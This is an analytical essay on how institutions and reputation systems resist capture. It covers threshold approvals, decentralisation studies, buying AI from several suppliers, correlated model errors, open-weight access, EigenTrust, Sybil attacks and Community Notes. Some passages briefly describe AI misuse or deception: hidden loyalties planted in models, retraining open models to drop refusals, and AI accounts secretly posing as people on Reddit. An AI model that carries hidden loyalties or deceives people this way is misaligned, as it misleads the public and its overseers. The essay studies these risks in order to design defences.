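Raising the threshold makes abuse less likely but paralysis more likely, and honest disagreement or absence makes the paralysis worse than the table suggests. The right threshold depends on whether a wrong approval or a wrong refusal would be harder to undo. An order to use AI-controlled weapons inside the country should need many approvals, since a wrong approval could end a democracy. A few approvals should be enough to pause a faulty benefits program, since a needless pause would cause some days of delay. In most AI systems, changes to the model or its standing instructions most need a threshold rule, because one change affects every later decision.

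The calculation also assumes that the seven holders are different people, which is hard to verify online, and that all of them are equally easy to capture.

### Are local governments easier to capture?

The American founders Alexander Hamilton, James Madison and John Jay thought that small governments were easier for a faction to dominate than large ones. Bardhan and Mookherjee, in *Capture and Governance at Local and National Levels*, built a model to find out when this is true. It works as follows:

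1. Voters are poor, middle-income or rich. Some in each class are informed and vote partly on policy, and the rich are at least as well informed as the others.
2. Campaign spending sways the uninformed voters.
3. Some of the rich fund a lobby, which gives money to the parties in return for policies that the rich prefer.
4. Each party chooses the policy that gives it the best chance of winning.

The parties act as if some people counted for more than others. A poor voter's weight is the share of the poor who are informed. A rich voter's weight is the share of the rich who are informed, plus *l* × *u* × *w*, where *l* is the share of the rich who contribute to the lobby, *u* is the effectiveness of campaign money, and *w* is the party's chance of winning. Campaign money becomes more effective as the share of uninformed voters rises.

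Suppose, with invented numbers, that 30 per cent of the poor and 90 per cent of the rich are informed, *u* is 0.6, and *l* and *w* are both 0.5. A rich voter then has a weight of 1.05 and a poor voter 0.3, a ratio of 3.5 to 1. Most of this advantage comes from the gap in information, since the ratio would be 3 to 1 even without donations. In a small town where nearly all the rich contribute and one party nearly always wins, *l* and *w* might both be 0.9, which would raise the ratio to about 4.6 to 1. If everyone were informed, campaign money would sway nobody and all voters would have equal weight.

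Local governments can be easier to capture because the rich in one town can organise more easily than the rich of a whole country, local politics gets less news coverage, and one party may dominate the district. But they can also be harder to capture. If local elections are less predictable than national ones, donating to the favourite is a worse investment. National parties can also spend donors' money wherever voters are easiest to sway, so the same donation may buy more influence over a national government. In a version of Bardhan and Mookherjee's model where districts differ in inequality and each extra sum of campaign money persuades fewer voters than the last, decentralisation increases capture in very unequal districts and reduces it in more equal ones.

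### Why comparisons of countries disagree

Fisman and Gatti, in *Decentralization and Corruption*, compared 57 countries between 1980 and 1995. Countries where local and regional governments did a larger share of public spending scored as less corrupt on a widely used index. When this share was one standard deviation higher, the rating was better by 0.4 standard deviations. By contrast, Fan, Lin and Treisman (2008), in *Political decentralization and corruption*, used a survey of more than 9,000 firms in 80 countries and found that firms reported more frequent bribery in countries with more tiers of government. With each additional tier, the probability that a firm said it never had to pay bribes fell by 6.7 percentage points.

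These results conflict less than they seem to, because the studies measured different kinds of decentralisation. Fisman and Gatti looked at which level of government spends the money, while the finding about tiers is about how many layers of officials a firm may have to deal with. The two are almost unrelated in Fan and colleagues' data (a correlation of 0.11), so a country can let its towns spend a great deal without putting many layers of government above them.

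Fan and colleagues explain the effect of tiers with an argument by the economists Andrei Shleifer and Robert Vishny. Suppose 100 firms want to open a shop, and each extra dollar in bribes deters one of them. If a single corrupt official issues the permits, he collects the most by charging $50, so 50 firms open and he receives $2,500. If a shop needs permits from four officials who set their bribes separately, each does best by charging $20. The total bribe is then $80, only 20 firms open, and the four officials collect $1,600 between them. Each official ignores the bribes that the other three lose when he charges more, so both the firms and the officials are worse off than with a single official.

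The same argument applies to the threshold rule. If a payment needs every official's consent, each official can demand a bribe for not blocking it. If a firm could instead get its permit from any one of the four offices, the offices would have to compete, and bribes should fall unless the officials colluded. Dividing power therefore tends to reduce extortion where people can choose which holder to deal with, and to increase it where they need every holder's consent.

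The studies also measured corruption differently. Fisman and Gatti used a perception index, while the firms reported what businesses like theirs had to pay. Fan and colleagues point out that experts rated Argentina and Macedonia about equally corrupt in 2000, although Argentines had been three and a half times as likely as Macedonians to report that an official expected a bribe. According to the World Bank's *Localizing Development*, perceptions are less reliable where corruption is high.

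Fisman and Gatti's result is rather fragile. Fan and colleagues found no significant relationship between the local share of spending and the bribes that firms reported, and Treisman had earlier found that the result weakened after accounting for countries' religious traditions. The result for tiers of government is more robust, since it also appears with indices of perceived corruption, but it holds only in the poorer countries. Causation could also run the other way, because corrupt rulers may create extra tiers to give their allies jobs.

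Firms in the survey also reported less frequent bribery where local governments collected more revenue relative to the size of the economy. Officials who keep local taxes may have a reason not to drive businesses away, though honest officials may also collect more tax. Whether local leaders were elected made no detectable difference to how often firms reported bribery.

### What happens inside countries

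Comparing towns within one country avoids many of these problems. *Political Decentralization* (Mookherjee, 2014) reviews many such studies, which broadly support the prediction that capture depends on local inequality. In Bangladesh, a programme that gave food to families who sent their children to school reached the poor less well in remote villages and in villages with unequal land ownership. After Argentina decentralised its secondary schools, those in better-off municipalities improved, while those in poorer ones fell further behind.

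Capture is not inevitable, and it can happen at higher levels of government as well as locally. In Indonesian experiments with cash payments for the poor, people who held local office got somewhat more than their share, but the effect was small. In the Indian state of West Bengal, village governments directed services to the poor about equally well everywhere, while higher levels of government sent less money to areas with more poverty and inequality.

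In Maharashtra, another Indian state, wages were lower and fewer poor people used government programmes where the Maratha caste owned most of the land. Yet trust in local leaders and other measures of community spirit were higher there. The poor relied on Maratha landlords for work and for help in bad times, which may be why they expressed trust. High trust in leaders is therefore weak evidence that the leaders deserve it.

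Local participation seems to work better when residents are informed. In an experiment in Uganda, communities helped monitor their health clinics. Child health improved greatly where residents also received information about the staff's performance, but not where they took part without it.

These findings suggest a problem with letting every small agency choose its own AI systems. A town council with no technical staff has to rely on what the supplier says, much like the model's uninformed voters. A national purchasing office could afford experts, but it would also be a single target for corruption, as the procurement agency in Albania seems to have been. A sensible compromise is for a central body to test the systems and publish the results, while each town chooses from several that passed. Corrupt testers could still exclude honest suppliers, so rejected suppliers need a right of appeal.

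### Buying AI from several suppliers

A government can divide work among AI suppliers by giving each a separate job. One company's model might score road contracts, another's review benefit claims and a third's check tax returns. Alternatively, all three models could judge every case, and the government would act only if two agreed.

Suppose an attacker has an independent 10 per cent chance of gaining control of each supplier an institution uses. If one supplier does all three of the institution's jobs, the attacker has a 10 per cent chance of controlling all of them. Giving each job to a different supplier cuts that chance to 0.1 per cent, but raises the chance that the attacker controls at least one job to 27 per cent. If all three suppliers instead work on every job and two must agree on each case, the attacker has a 2.8 per cent chance of being able to force decisions in all three jobs,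 and otherwise cannot force them in any.

Joint decisions use about three times as much computing, and they rely on a program that collects the three answers. Whoever maintains that program could make it ignore two of them. The suppliers may also rent computers from the same cloud company, or all be subject to a government that can order them to comply. If one organisation can control all three suppliers, capturing that organisation is enough to control the decision.

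Competition between suppliers can help a corrupt leader. Suppose each supplier's model independently has a 90 per cent chance of refusing to draw up a list of journalists to arrest. A leader with one supplier has a 10 per cent chance of getting the list, but a leader who can try three has a 27 per cent chance. Having several suppliers restrains a leader only if the leader cannot choose whichever one complies.

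### Do models from different companies make the same mistakes?

The benefit of joint decisions also depends on how often the three models are wrong about the same cases. Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025), in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, compared the answers of 71 models to 14,042 multiple-choice questions. When two models were both wrong, they gave the same wrong answer about 60 per cent of the time, compared with 33 per cent if they had picked at random among the three wrong answers. Models from the same company made more similar errors, but so did pairs of accurate models from different companies. *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (2025) also found that more accurate models made more similar errors, in a study of 130 models that compared each only with models from other developers. Buying better models from rival companies may therefore provide less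 variety than buyers expect.

Several researchers have calculated how many independent votes a panel of models is worth. If the errors of *n* models have an average correlation of *r*, the panel is worth *n* / (1 + (*n* − 1) × *r*) independent votes. Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, asked nine models from seven developers whether one sentence followed from another, contradicted it or did neither, and took the majority view of 100 people as the right answer. The average correlation was 0.39, so the nine models were worth about 2.2 votes. At that correlation, adding models could not raise the total above 2.6. All nine were wrong on 51 of 1,000 items, compared with fewer than one expected if their errors had been independent. The panel was right 72.0 per cent of the time and its best member 71.8 per cent.

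Other panels did somewhat better but had the same problem. In *Agreement Overstates Evidence* (2026), ten models were worth about 3.5 independent votes. *SynthAVE* (2026) describes a panel of 21 model-prompt combinations that was worth about 2.6, though it outperformed each of its members. The members' errors correlated at 0.53 within a model family and 0.34 between families, so adding another company's model helps more than adding another prompt for the same model.

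*The Oracle's Fingerprint* (Spiro, 2026) reports a much higher correlation of 0.77 between the forecasting errors of GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini. This figure is hard to interpret because the method subtracts the same outcome from each forecast. Two forecasters who answered "50 per cent" to every question would have perfectly correlated errors even if they had shared no information.

Much of the agreement between models may reflect the difficulty of the questions. Models that get easy questions right and hard ones wrong will often fail together, even if they have nothing else in common. Jo, Garg and Raghavan (2026), in *The Subjectivity of Monoculture*, reanalysed the questions that Kim and colleagues had used and accounted for difficulty. The excess agreement shrank sharply, and for some pairs it became slightly negative. But the result depended on which models they included. When they looked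 only at OpenAI's models, which presumably have a good deal in common, the models seemed almost unrelated, because the analysis treated every shared mistake as a sign that the question was hard.

Kohli also allowed for difficulty but found that it explained only 7 to 14 per cent of the panel's shortfall on the main set of questions. Kohli measured difficulty by how much the 100 people disagreed, while Jo and colleagues inferred it from the models' mistakes. If every model got a question wrong but nearly all the people got it right, Kohli would count it as a shared blind spot, and Jo and colleagues would count it as a hard question.

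For a ministry, this disagreement matters mostly for choosing a remedy. If all three models pass a forged invoice, the ministry pays it, whatever the reason for their mistake. A forger can also test invoices on one model until it accepts them, and hope the others share its weakness. But if the models failed because the forgery was good, a fourth model probably won't help, and the ministry should send someone to the warehouse to check for the goods. If they failed because they were trained on similar data, a model trained on different data might catch the forgery.

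Buyers can look for such differences. *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models* (Tieman and Markou, 2026) compared 38 models by compressing their answers to open-ended questions. Two models' answers share patterns if a program can compress them much more together than separately. On ten unrelated tests, excess agreement on wrong answers was 0.167 for the most similar pairs and 0.086 for the most different pairs, on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is the maximum. Choosing dissimilar models might therefore remove about half of this excess agreement, although the study shows a correlation and did not test purchasing decisions. The method needs only the models' answers, so buyers could use it without access to their internal workings.

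Models that make the same mistakes can still be the better choice if they are more accurate. Two models that are wrong on the same 2 per cent of cases will both fail on 2 per cent of cases, while two independent models that are each wrong 20 per cent of the time will both fail on 4 per cent. Hedden and Raghavan (2026), in *Algorithmic Monoculture and its Critics*, argue more generally that the usual objections to making all decisions of one type with a single algorithm either fail or are not decisive. Their examples come from fields such as hiring and lending, where the main worry is honest error. The case for a single algorithm is much weaker where somebody wants to capture it, because whoever succeeded would control every decision.

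Models that make similar mistakes also do not necessarily share a secret loyalty. An executive who plants one in a company's model has no obvious way to plant it in a rival's, unless the rival builds on that model or trains on its output. Using several suppliers therefore probably protects better against a corrupt developer than against a forger who exploits weaknesses all the models share.

### Who should have access to powerful models?

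When a government buys AI from several companies, people outside the government gain little. If only officials and a few executives can use the strongest models, journalists, courts and opposition parties will struggle to check what those officials and executives do. Open weights, supervised access to companies' models, or publicly funded AI could widen access.

The developer of an open-weight model publishes its weights, the numbers that training produces, so that anyone with enough computing power can run and modify the model. This is the hardest form of access to take away, because neither the developer nor a government can withdraw a model that thousands of people have already copied. A newspaper could use one to search public contracts without revealing what it was looking for to the company that supplies the ministry's AI. Outsiders can also examine the weights for a hidden aim.

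But the features that protect the newspaper also protect criminals. Users can retrain an open model to stop refusing harmful requests, and the developer cannot monitor what they do with it or recall it after discovering a danger. Suppose one user in 100,000 would use a model to cause a disaster and could do so alone. The chance that at least one would do it is about 0.1 per cent among 100 institutions, but almost 100 per cent among a million users. Publishing such a model amounts to a threshold rule with a *k* of 1, because any user can act without anyone else's consent.

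Much of the dispute is therefore about what a single user could do. Rigging a national budget requires many people to cooperate or stay silent, so it becomes harder when more of them have the tools to spot it. If a model could guide one person through making a dangerous virus, each additional user would add to the risk, and defenders with the same model might still need months to produce a vaccine. Cyberattacks are harder to classify, because the same model can help an attacker find a flaw and help the software's owner repair it. Whether attackers or defenders benefit more probably depends on how quickly owners install repairs.

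Open weights also equalise power less than they appear to. A company can publish one model and keep a stronger one for itself. A government with 100,000 specialised chips can run far more copies of an open model than a newspaper with eight. Plotters could use an open model to replace the staff who might have refused to help them, without first corrupting an AI company. And if hundreds of agencies build on the same open model, a flaw or hidden loyalty in it could spread to all of them, even though no single company runs their systems.

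Supervised access avoids some of these dangers. The law could require a company to offer courts, auditors, opposition parties and the press the same models it sells to the government, while letting it keep the weights and monitor for dangerous uses. But the company could then read its critics' questions or cut them off. The law could let the company block a specific dangerous request immediately and require the consent of several independent bodies before it closes an account. An outside body could hold the records of critics' questions and require the company to give a reason before reading them.

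Public AI infrastructure means computing centres and models that the state funds for universities, local governments and other public bodies to use. It would reduce their dependence on a few companies, and publicly funded researchers could study risks that a company would rather not publicise. But it could also move control from several companies to one ministry. A public computing centre could act as a check on the government only if ministers could not cut its budget at will or dismiss its board members. Otherwise a prime minister who disliked an auditor's questions could cut off the auditor's access to the centre.

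## Trust between peers without a central authority

A rule that four of seven officials must approve a payment gives no protection if one person controls four of the seven accounts. A ministry can easily rule this out because somebody hired the officials and has met them. Online, often nobody has met the participants, so peer-to-peer trust systems rely on ratings, such as those that buyers and sellers in a marketplace give each other after every sale. These systems appeal to people worried about capture because there is no central certifier to bribe.

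Peer trust systems are meant to answer at least one of three questions: whether an account belongs to one real person, whether that person has behaved well, and whether a particular statement is sound. Answering one does little to answer the others. A passport shows that a road builder exists, but not that he lays the gravel he bills for. Even if his record is spotless, he may lie about a competitor, and a tip may be true even if it comes from a new, anonymous account.

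### How EigenTrust works

Kamvar, Schlosser and Garcia-Molina (2003), in *The EigenTrust Algorithm for Reputation Management in P2P Networks*, proposed one of the best-known methods for judging behaviour. They wanted to stop people on file-sharing networks from passing off broken or tampered files as genuine. Their idea was that participants should trust those who have served them well, and should also give weight to those people's opinions of others. It works as follows:

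1. Each participant *i* counts its good experiences with participant *j* and subtracts the bad ones. The result is *s*ᵢⱼ.
2. It replaces negative results with zero and divides each by the total, so *c*ᵢⱼ = max(*s*ᵢⱼ, 0) / Σⱼ max(*s*ᵢⱼ, 0). Everyone's ratings then add up to 1.
3. The system starts by giving all the trust to a few "pre-trusted" participants. The list *p* shows how much each of them gets.
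4. It then updates everyone's score with *t*(k+1) = (1 − *a*)*C*ᵀ*t*(k) + *ap*, and repeats this until the scores stop changing.

Here *t*(k) is the list of scores after *k* rounds and *C* is the table of all the ratings *c*ᵢⱼ. The term *C*ᵀ*t*(k) adds up the ratings each participant has received, each multiplied by the rater's own score. The number *a*, between 0 and 1, is the share of all trust that goes back to the pre-trusted participants in every round. The system treats anyone who has rated nobody as trusting the pre-trusted participants.

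The division in step 2 stops a cheat from giving a friend a rating of a million. Its drawback is that someone who has cheated *i* gets a zero, the same as a stranger.

Suppose three building firms subcontract to one another. Firm A gives 0.75 of its trust to B and 0.25 to C, B divides its trust equally between A and C, and C has dealt only with A. Only A is pre-trusted, and *a* is 0.2.

| Round | A | B | C |
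|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 1.00 | 0.00 | 0.00 |
| 1 | 0.20 | 0.60 | 0.20 |
| 2 | 0.60 | 0.12 | 0.28 |
| 3 | 0.47 | 0.36 | 0.17 |
| Final | 0.49 | 0.29 | 0.22 |

In round 2, for example, C gets 0.8 × (0.25 × 0.20 + 0.5 × 0.60) = 0.28.

### A ring of fake accounts

Suppose a fraudster opens fake accounts that praise one another and rate nobody else. The table shows the share of total trust these accounts end up with.

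| Pre-trusted accounts | Honest firms' ratings of the ring | Ring of 7 fakes | Ring of 97 fakes |
|---|---|---|---|
| All accounts equally | None | 70% | 97% |
| A only | None | 0% | 0% |
| A only | C gives it a quarter of its trust | 18% | 18% |
| A and one fake, equally | None | 50% | 50% |

If no honest firm has rated the ring, its share of the trust equals its share of *p*. If *p* treats every account equally, whoever opens the most accounts therefore gets the most trust. If only A is pre-trusted, the fakes get no trust, however highly they rate one another.

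The third row is more realistic, because a fraudster can do a few honest jobs for C to earn a good rating. In each round the ring loses a fifth of its trust to A and recirculates the rest among its members, so it ends up with four times as much trust as C passes to it per round. If *a* were 0.05, the multiple would be 19. A high *a* weakens rings, but it also concentrates trust on the pre-trusted participants and the people they happen to know.

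Kamvar and colleagues tested EigenTrust in simulations of small networks. When 40 per cent of participants formed a ring and supplied only bad files, about 87 per cent of downloads were bad without the method and about 10 per cent with it. Honest participants' mistakes accounted for roughly half of the 10 per cent.

Cheats did better when they also supplied good files. When 20 of the 73 participants were cheats who did this half the time, 28 per cent of downloads were bad. It was more efficient still for some accounts to behave perfectly and give all their trust to others that cheated. About 500 good uploads then led to some 5,000 bad downloads, twice as many as when each cheat mixed good and bad files.

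EigenTrust does not deal with someone who supplies 99 good files and then a virus. This is a serious gap for preventing corruption, because an official can handle 99 small contracts honestly and then steal from the hundredth, which is worth more than all the others combined. *SybilGuard* (Yu et al., 2008) makes the same point about fake identities, which can behave well until an attack would gain them more than they gave up by behaving well.

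The choice of *p* matters most. Kamvar and colleagues call the pre-trusted participants "essential" and suggest choosing very few, such as the network's designers. Stannat, Ileri and colleagues (2021), in *Achieving Sybil-Proofness in Distributed Work Systems*, conclude that EigenTrust is therefore not fully distributed. The short list is in effect a central authority, and a captor who gets one crony onto a list of two gets half the trust, as in the last row of the table.

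The people on the list have less power than a conventional certifier. In the simulations, they rarely had the highest scores, and most of the information came from everyone else. The system can keep their names secret to make them harder to bribe, but then outsiders can't check the list for cronies. An institution would probably do better to publish the list and require several independent bodies to approve any change to it.

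### Why fake identities are hard to rule out

In a Sybil attack, one actor gains influence by posing as many participants. Douceur's *The Sybil Attack* showed why a system without a central authority can hardly prevent this. Participants know one another only through messages, so two accounts can prove they belong to different participants only by doing something one participant could not do alone, such as solving two hard puzzles at once.

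This leads to four problems. First, an attacker with ρ times the resources of the weakest honest participant can pass as ρ participants. If a cheap phone must be able to pass the test, an attacker with the computing power of 10,000 phones can pass as 10,000 people. Second, everyone has to take the test at the same time, because otherwise the attacker can use the same computers for one fake participant after another.

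Vouching does not solve the problem either. If a newcomer needs *q* vouchers, *q* colluding participants can vouch for as many fake identities as they like. If honest participants test newcomers at different times, even the weakest attacker can present a different identity to each group of *q* testers. With 1,000 honest participants and five vouchers required, that attacker can create 200 identities.

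A system could avoid these problems if participants had nearly equal resources, took every test at the same time, and each needed more participants to vouch for them than there were dishonest participants in the whole system. Douceur considers these conditions unrealistic at a large scale. More than two decades later, *A Survey of Recent Advancements in Secure Peer-to-Peer Networks* (2025) still attributes the vulnerability of peer-to-peer networks to their lack of admission control and a trusted authority.

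*A Survey of Solutions to the Sybil Attack* points out that the authority must also ensure each participant gets exactly one certificate, and that Douceur offers no method for this. Systems can also depend on an authority implicitly. One that identifies computers by their internet addresses relies on the bodies that allocate those addresses, and one that asks for a phone number relies on phone companies.

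### Which scoring rules can resist fakes?

Cheng and Friedman (2005), in *Sybilproof reputation mechanisms*, proved that no symmetric scoring rule can guarantee that participants never gain by creating fake identities, except useless rules such as giving everyone the same score. A rule is symmetric if scores depend only on the pattern of ratings and not on who anyone is, so swapping two participants' names would just swap their scores.

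An attacker who ranks 50th out of 100 participants can create 100 fakes whose ratings of one another copy the ratings in the real network. One fake is then in exactly the same position as the top participant, so a symmetric rule must give both the same score. In the lecture notes *Network Economics*, Loiseau (2016) adds that no symmetric rule can protect the ranking even against an attacker who creates only one fake.

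Asymmetric rules treat some participants differently, usually by measuring trust from a chosen starting point. Asymmetry is necessary but not sufficient to stop cheats from gaining trust by adding fake participants. EigenTrust is asymmetric when only A is pre-trusted, yet in the example a cheat with a quarter of C's trust can raise its score from 4 to 10 per cent by adding a single fake that exchanges praise with it.

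The maximum-flow rule is better at resisting fake participants. It treats ratings as pipes of different widths, and a participant's score is the amount of water that can reach them from the starting point. Participants cannot raise their own scores by creating fakes, because huge pipes between fakes do not widen the pipes that lead in from honest participants.

Under maximum flow, participants can still improve their rank by lowering somebody else's score. Suppose the starting point gives V a trust of 1 and X a trust of 0.5, and both pass all of it on to W. W then scores 1.5 and V scores 1. If V moves its rating of W to a fake account that nobody else trusts, W drops to 0.5 and V overtakes it. Stannat and colleagues state that maximum flow protects ranks as well as scores, but this example supports Loiseau's claim that it protects only scores. PathRank, which ranks participants by their shortest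 path from the starting point, protects both. V cannot overtake W by cutting a path that runs through V, because V is already closer to the starting point.

Stannat and colleagues identify a more practical weakness of maximum flow. No fake identity can score higher than its creator, but the creator can make a thousand that each score nearly as high and collect favours on behalf of all of them.

*Anduin* (2026) describes a marketplace for AI agents in which trust flows from a buyer to the providers it has already paid, then to other buyers who paid those providers, and then to new providers whom those buyers paid. If the buyer has spent $500 in total, no new provider can score above 500, even if fake buyers invent sales. A fraudster who wants a fake buyer to pass on $100 of trust has to spend $100 with a provider that the real buyer has already paid. But many new providers may reach the maximum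 score, and the buyer then can't use the scores to tell them apart.

This design starts from each buyer's own view of whom to trust, so there is no central list to capture. That works for shoppers, who can disagree. But a ministry has to award the contract to one firm, so somebody has to decide whose view to start from.

### How cheap have fake people become?

Kamvar and colleagues proposed deterring mass registration with a puzzle that computers could not solve, such as reading distorted text. This defence is now mostly ineffective. In 2024, researchers at ETH Zurich built a program that solved every image puzzle it was given in Google's widely used reCAPTCHA v2.

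Phone checks are a weak barrier to fake accounts. University of Cambridge researchers tracked the prices that sellers charge for verifying a fake account by text message. In the year to July 2025, the average price was $4.93 in Japan, but $0.26 in the United States and $0.10 in Britain. At the British price, verifying a million accounts would cost about $100,000.

Convincing fake accounts used to be expensive to run. In an experiment that became public in 2025, researchers at the University of Zurich secretly used AI to post more than 1,700 comments on a Reddit forum where people invite others to change their minds. Some accounts claimed personal histories, such as having worked as a trauma counsellor. An early draft of the study reported that the AI accounts changed people's minds several times as often as human commenters did. The researchers did not publish the study after protests about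 the lack of consent, so this figure should be treated with caution. It is clearer that the forum's users and moderators had not realised AI was writing the comments.

The number of accounts on a network can be a poor guide to how many are active or how many people own them. Moltbook, a social network for AI agents, had more than 770,000 registered agents, of which about 12 per cent were active during one study (Ruan, 2026, *Governance by Design*). In early 2026 the security company Wiz got into Moltbook's database and found 1.5 million agents belonging to about 17,000 people, an average of about 88 each. The accounts were openly AI agents, so their number is evidence of easy registration rather than deception. But if each agent had a vote, 1 per cent of the owners could have outvoted everyone else by registering more agents.

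More fakes also make some older defences weaker than they seemed. In the simulations in *Flow-based reputation* (2012), an attacker needed as many fake users as real ones to cut a target's reputation to about 40 per cent of its original level, which could have seemed reassuring in 2012.

### Checking that participants are real

Vouching networks identify likely fakes by their connections to other accounts. *Manipulation-resistant reputation for peer-to-peer scientific publishing* (2026) explains that methods such as SybilGuard and SybilRank assume that honest people are well connected to one another and have few links to fakes. These methods spread trust from known honest accounts along short random paths, so little of it should reach the fakes. When the Spanish social network Tuenti tried SybilRank, about 90 per cent of the 200,000 accounts it ranked as most suspicious deserved suspension,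 compared with about 5 per cent of those that staff inspected after user complaints.

*Sybil-Resilient Online Content Voting* (Tran, Min and colleagues, 2009) describes a system that limits an attacker's bogus votes to about one for each link from an honest user. This protection depends on attackers having few such links, which is a less safe assumption now. The protection was strong when making a thousand friends took years, but an AI system that can hold a thousand friendly conversations at once could get a thousand links, and so about a thousand votes.

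A system can require a deposit for each identity, which the owner loses if others show that the identity is fake. Deposits work well against petty fraud but are much less effective against the corruption that matters most. At €50 each, a thousand fake identities would tie up €50,000, which is trivial compared with the sums at stake in the Albanian procurement case. A deposit high enough to stop that kind of scheme would also exclude most honest people.

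Proof of personhood tries to give each human exactly one credential. World, a project that OpenAI's Sam Altman co-founded, does this by scanning people's irises with a device called an Orb. The holder can use a zero-knowledge proof to show they are on the list of registered people without revealing which entry is theirs. Irises are hard to counterfeit, but whoever controls the Orbs or the list might add people who do not exist. World has offered people cryptocurrency for signing up, and in May 2025 Kenya's High Court ordered it to delete the biometric data it had collected there without valid consent.

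Official documents already reach billions of people and need no new hardware. But a ruler who controls the registry can invent citizens or refuse papers to opponents, so documents are least reliable when people want protection from the state itself. Criminals can also steal them. In June 2025 the US Justice Department said that North Korean workers had used stolen and fake identities to get remote jobs at more than 100 American companies.

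Having several credential issuers would make it harder for any one issuer to exclude a critic. But if five issuers each give a person one credential without comparing lists, that person can have five identities. This is tolerable in many cases, because a fivefold advantage is far less dangerous than an unlimited one.

The "pseudonym party" comes closest to meeting Douceur's conditions, but it is also the least convenient remedy. People gather in person at the same time in many places, and each gets one anonymous token. Everyone is tested simultaneously and with equal resources, since each person has only one body and AI cannot help anyone attend two gatherings at once.

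| Remedy | What an attacker needs | Who could capture it |
|---|---|---|
| Vouching network | Links from honest people | Whoever chooses the first trusted accounts, or a group that vouches for its friends |
| Deposit | Money | Rich participants, and whoever decides which deposits to confiscate |
| Biometrics | Control of devices or the list, or willing sellers | The company that runs the scanners |
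| Official documents | Stolen or forged papers | The government, or a corrupt registry clerk |
| Pseudonym party | Extra tokens or paid attendees | The organisers at each site |

None of these remedies stops a real person from selling or renting out a credential. An employer could collect workers' credentials and have one AI agent use them all, much as employers could once march workers to the polls. Frequent renewal helps a little, because the buyer has to find the seller again each time.

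Identity checks also create problems for newcomers and people who need anonymity. *Manipulation-resistant reputation for peer-to-peer scientific publishing* cites Friedman and Resnick's finding that everyone has to distrust newcomers when new names are free, because any newcomer may be a cheat who has started again. Their solution is a free pseudonym that nobody can replace. An official could then report corruption under a false name and build up a record of accurate reports, but could not shed a bad record by choosing a new name. This still requires somebody to make sure that each person gets only one pseudonym.

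### Community Notes

Community Notes, on the social network X, mostly tries to judge statements rather than people. Users write notes that correct or add context to a post, other users rate them, and X shows a note to everyone if people who usually disagree both find it helpful. Its core is a model that predicts each rating:

predicted rating = μ + *i*ᵤ + *i*ₙ + *f*ᵤ × *f*ₙ

Here μ is the average rating, *i*ᵤ is how generously user *u* tends to rate, and *f*ᵤ is the user's position on a scale of opinion. The model infers the scale from who agrees with whom, so X does not ask for anyone's politics. The note's position is *f*ₙ, and *i*ₙ is the approval that remains after allowing for the other terms. In the basic version, X shows a note if *i*ₙ is at least about 0.4.

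Suppose ten users have a position of −1 and ten have +1, μ is 0.5, and everyone is equally generous. If both sides rate a note 1, then *i*ₙ is 0.5 and the note appears. If the +1 side rates it 1 and the other side rates it 0, the model fits these ratings perfectly with an *f*ₙ of 0.5 and an *i*ₙ of 0, so the note stays hidden. Another 80 supporters from the +1 side would raise its average rating from 50 to 90 per cent but leave *i*ₙ at 0. (The real model also penalises large values, which changes the numbers slightly.)

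Fake accounts that all take one side therefore achieve very little. An attacker needs accounts that have a record of disagreeing with one another but then agree on the note the attacker wants to influence. Running such accounts was tedious for people, but an AI system could easily run a few hundred of them for months. X requires raters to have a verified phone number and an account at least six months old, so the system relies on phone companies and on X to keep fake accounts out.

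Published notes seem fairly accurate, at least in medicine. In 2024, a team led by researchers at the University of California San Diego checked 205 notes about COVID-19 vaccines and judged 97.5 per cent of them entirely accurate.

Speed and coverage are much worse. A 2025 study by researchers at the University of Washington and Stanford, covering about 40,000 posts, found that a note cut later reposts by about 46 per cent. It cut reposts over a post's whole life by only about 12 per cent, because most of the sharing happened before the note appeared. The Digital Democracy Institute of the Americas found that more than 90 per cent of the notes written up to March 2025 never reached the public. The average wait for the rest fell from over 100 days in 2022 to about 14 days in 2025, still far too long to correct a rumour on the eve of an election.

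Suppressing a note is easier than forcing one through. *Community Notes are Vulnerable to Rater Bias and Manipulation* (Truong et al., 2025) simulated the algorithm and found that between 5 and 20 per cent of raters, acting together, could keep chosen helpful notes hidden. The raters were simulated and X has other safeguards, but the result follows from requiring both sides to agree. A president's loyal supporters could keep accurate notes about the president's bribes hidden without any fake accounts, by rejecting every such note. The algorithm measures agreement between people who usually disagree, which is often a good sign of truth, but it works worst on the accusations that divide people most.

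AI can help produce Community Notes faster. Forethought's *Design Sketches* (2025) reports that bots had begun to write notes on X, though human raters still had to approve them. It estimates that a good AI-written note might cost 1 to 10 cents, so cost should not be much of an obstacle to covering any widely read post. Leaving approval to human raters seems sensible, because a captured bot can propose a slanted note but can't publish it. However, the raters may become the bottleneck, and a flood of proposed notes would mean each note gets less attention.

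Forethought also suggests letting a program predict which notes both sides would find helpful, so that notes can appear before enough people have rated them. Readers' actual reactions would then be used to check the predictions. This would probably speed up notes more than any other change, but it would move the first decision about which notes appear from thousands of raters to whoever trains the program. Forethought's proposal for AI systems that score public figures on whether their past claims and promises held up has the same problem. Such scores would help people judge a minister's record, so the minister would have a strong reason to influence how the system chose its sources.

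The company that runs the system could also capture it. In February 2025 X's owner, Elon Musk, complained that governments and traditional media were gaming Community Notes, and promised to fix it. Whether or not he was right, he had the power to change the rules. But X publishes the code and the rating data, so outsiders can recalculate the results and notice if a note that should have appeared is missing. Such openness is unusual. Christiano (2016), in *Provably manipulation-resistant reputation systems*, observes that many reputation systems depend on keeping their algorithms secret, which makes them harder to manipulate but also harder to audit.

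### How small groups come to rule wikis

A community that begins with equal members and no founders' list can still end up controlled by a few. In 1911 the sociologist Robert Michels argued that democratic organisations become oligarchies as they grow, and called this the "iron law of oligarchy". Shaw and Hill (2014), in *Laboratories of Oligarchy?*, tested this claim on 683 wikis, which are websites that readers can edit. Wiki administrators have extra powers, such as blocking users and protecting pages.

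As the wikis grew, they became less likely to appoint new administrators. Existing administrators did more of the editing on pages about how to run the wiki, and they undid more edits by experienced contributors. The last finding is the most telling because growing sites attract more vandals, but vandalism is unlikely to explain it when experienced contributors are not usually vandals. The study can't show that the administrators governed badly. An early group may stay in charge because it knows the work and nobody else wants it.

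A 2018 study by TeBlunthuis, Shaw and Hill, also of hundreds of wikis, supports part of this account. They found that rules became harder to change over time and that quality control may put newcomers off.

AI could strengthen the tendency of wiki administrators to hold on to power. As a wiki grows, they have at least one reason to share power, because they need help patrolling pages and settling disputes. If AI agents do that work, the founders can run a site of any size by themselves. This is the many-hands argument on a small scale, though no study of wikis appears to have tested it.

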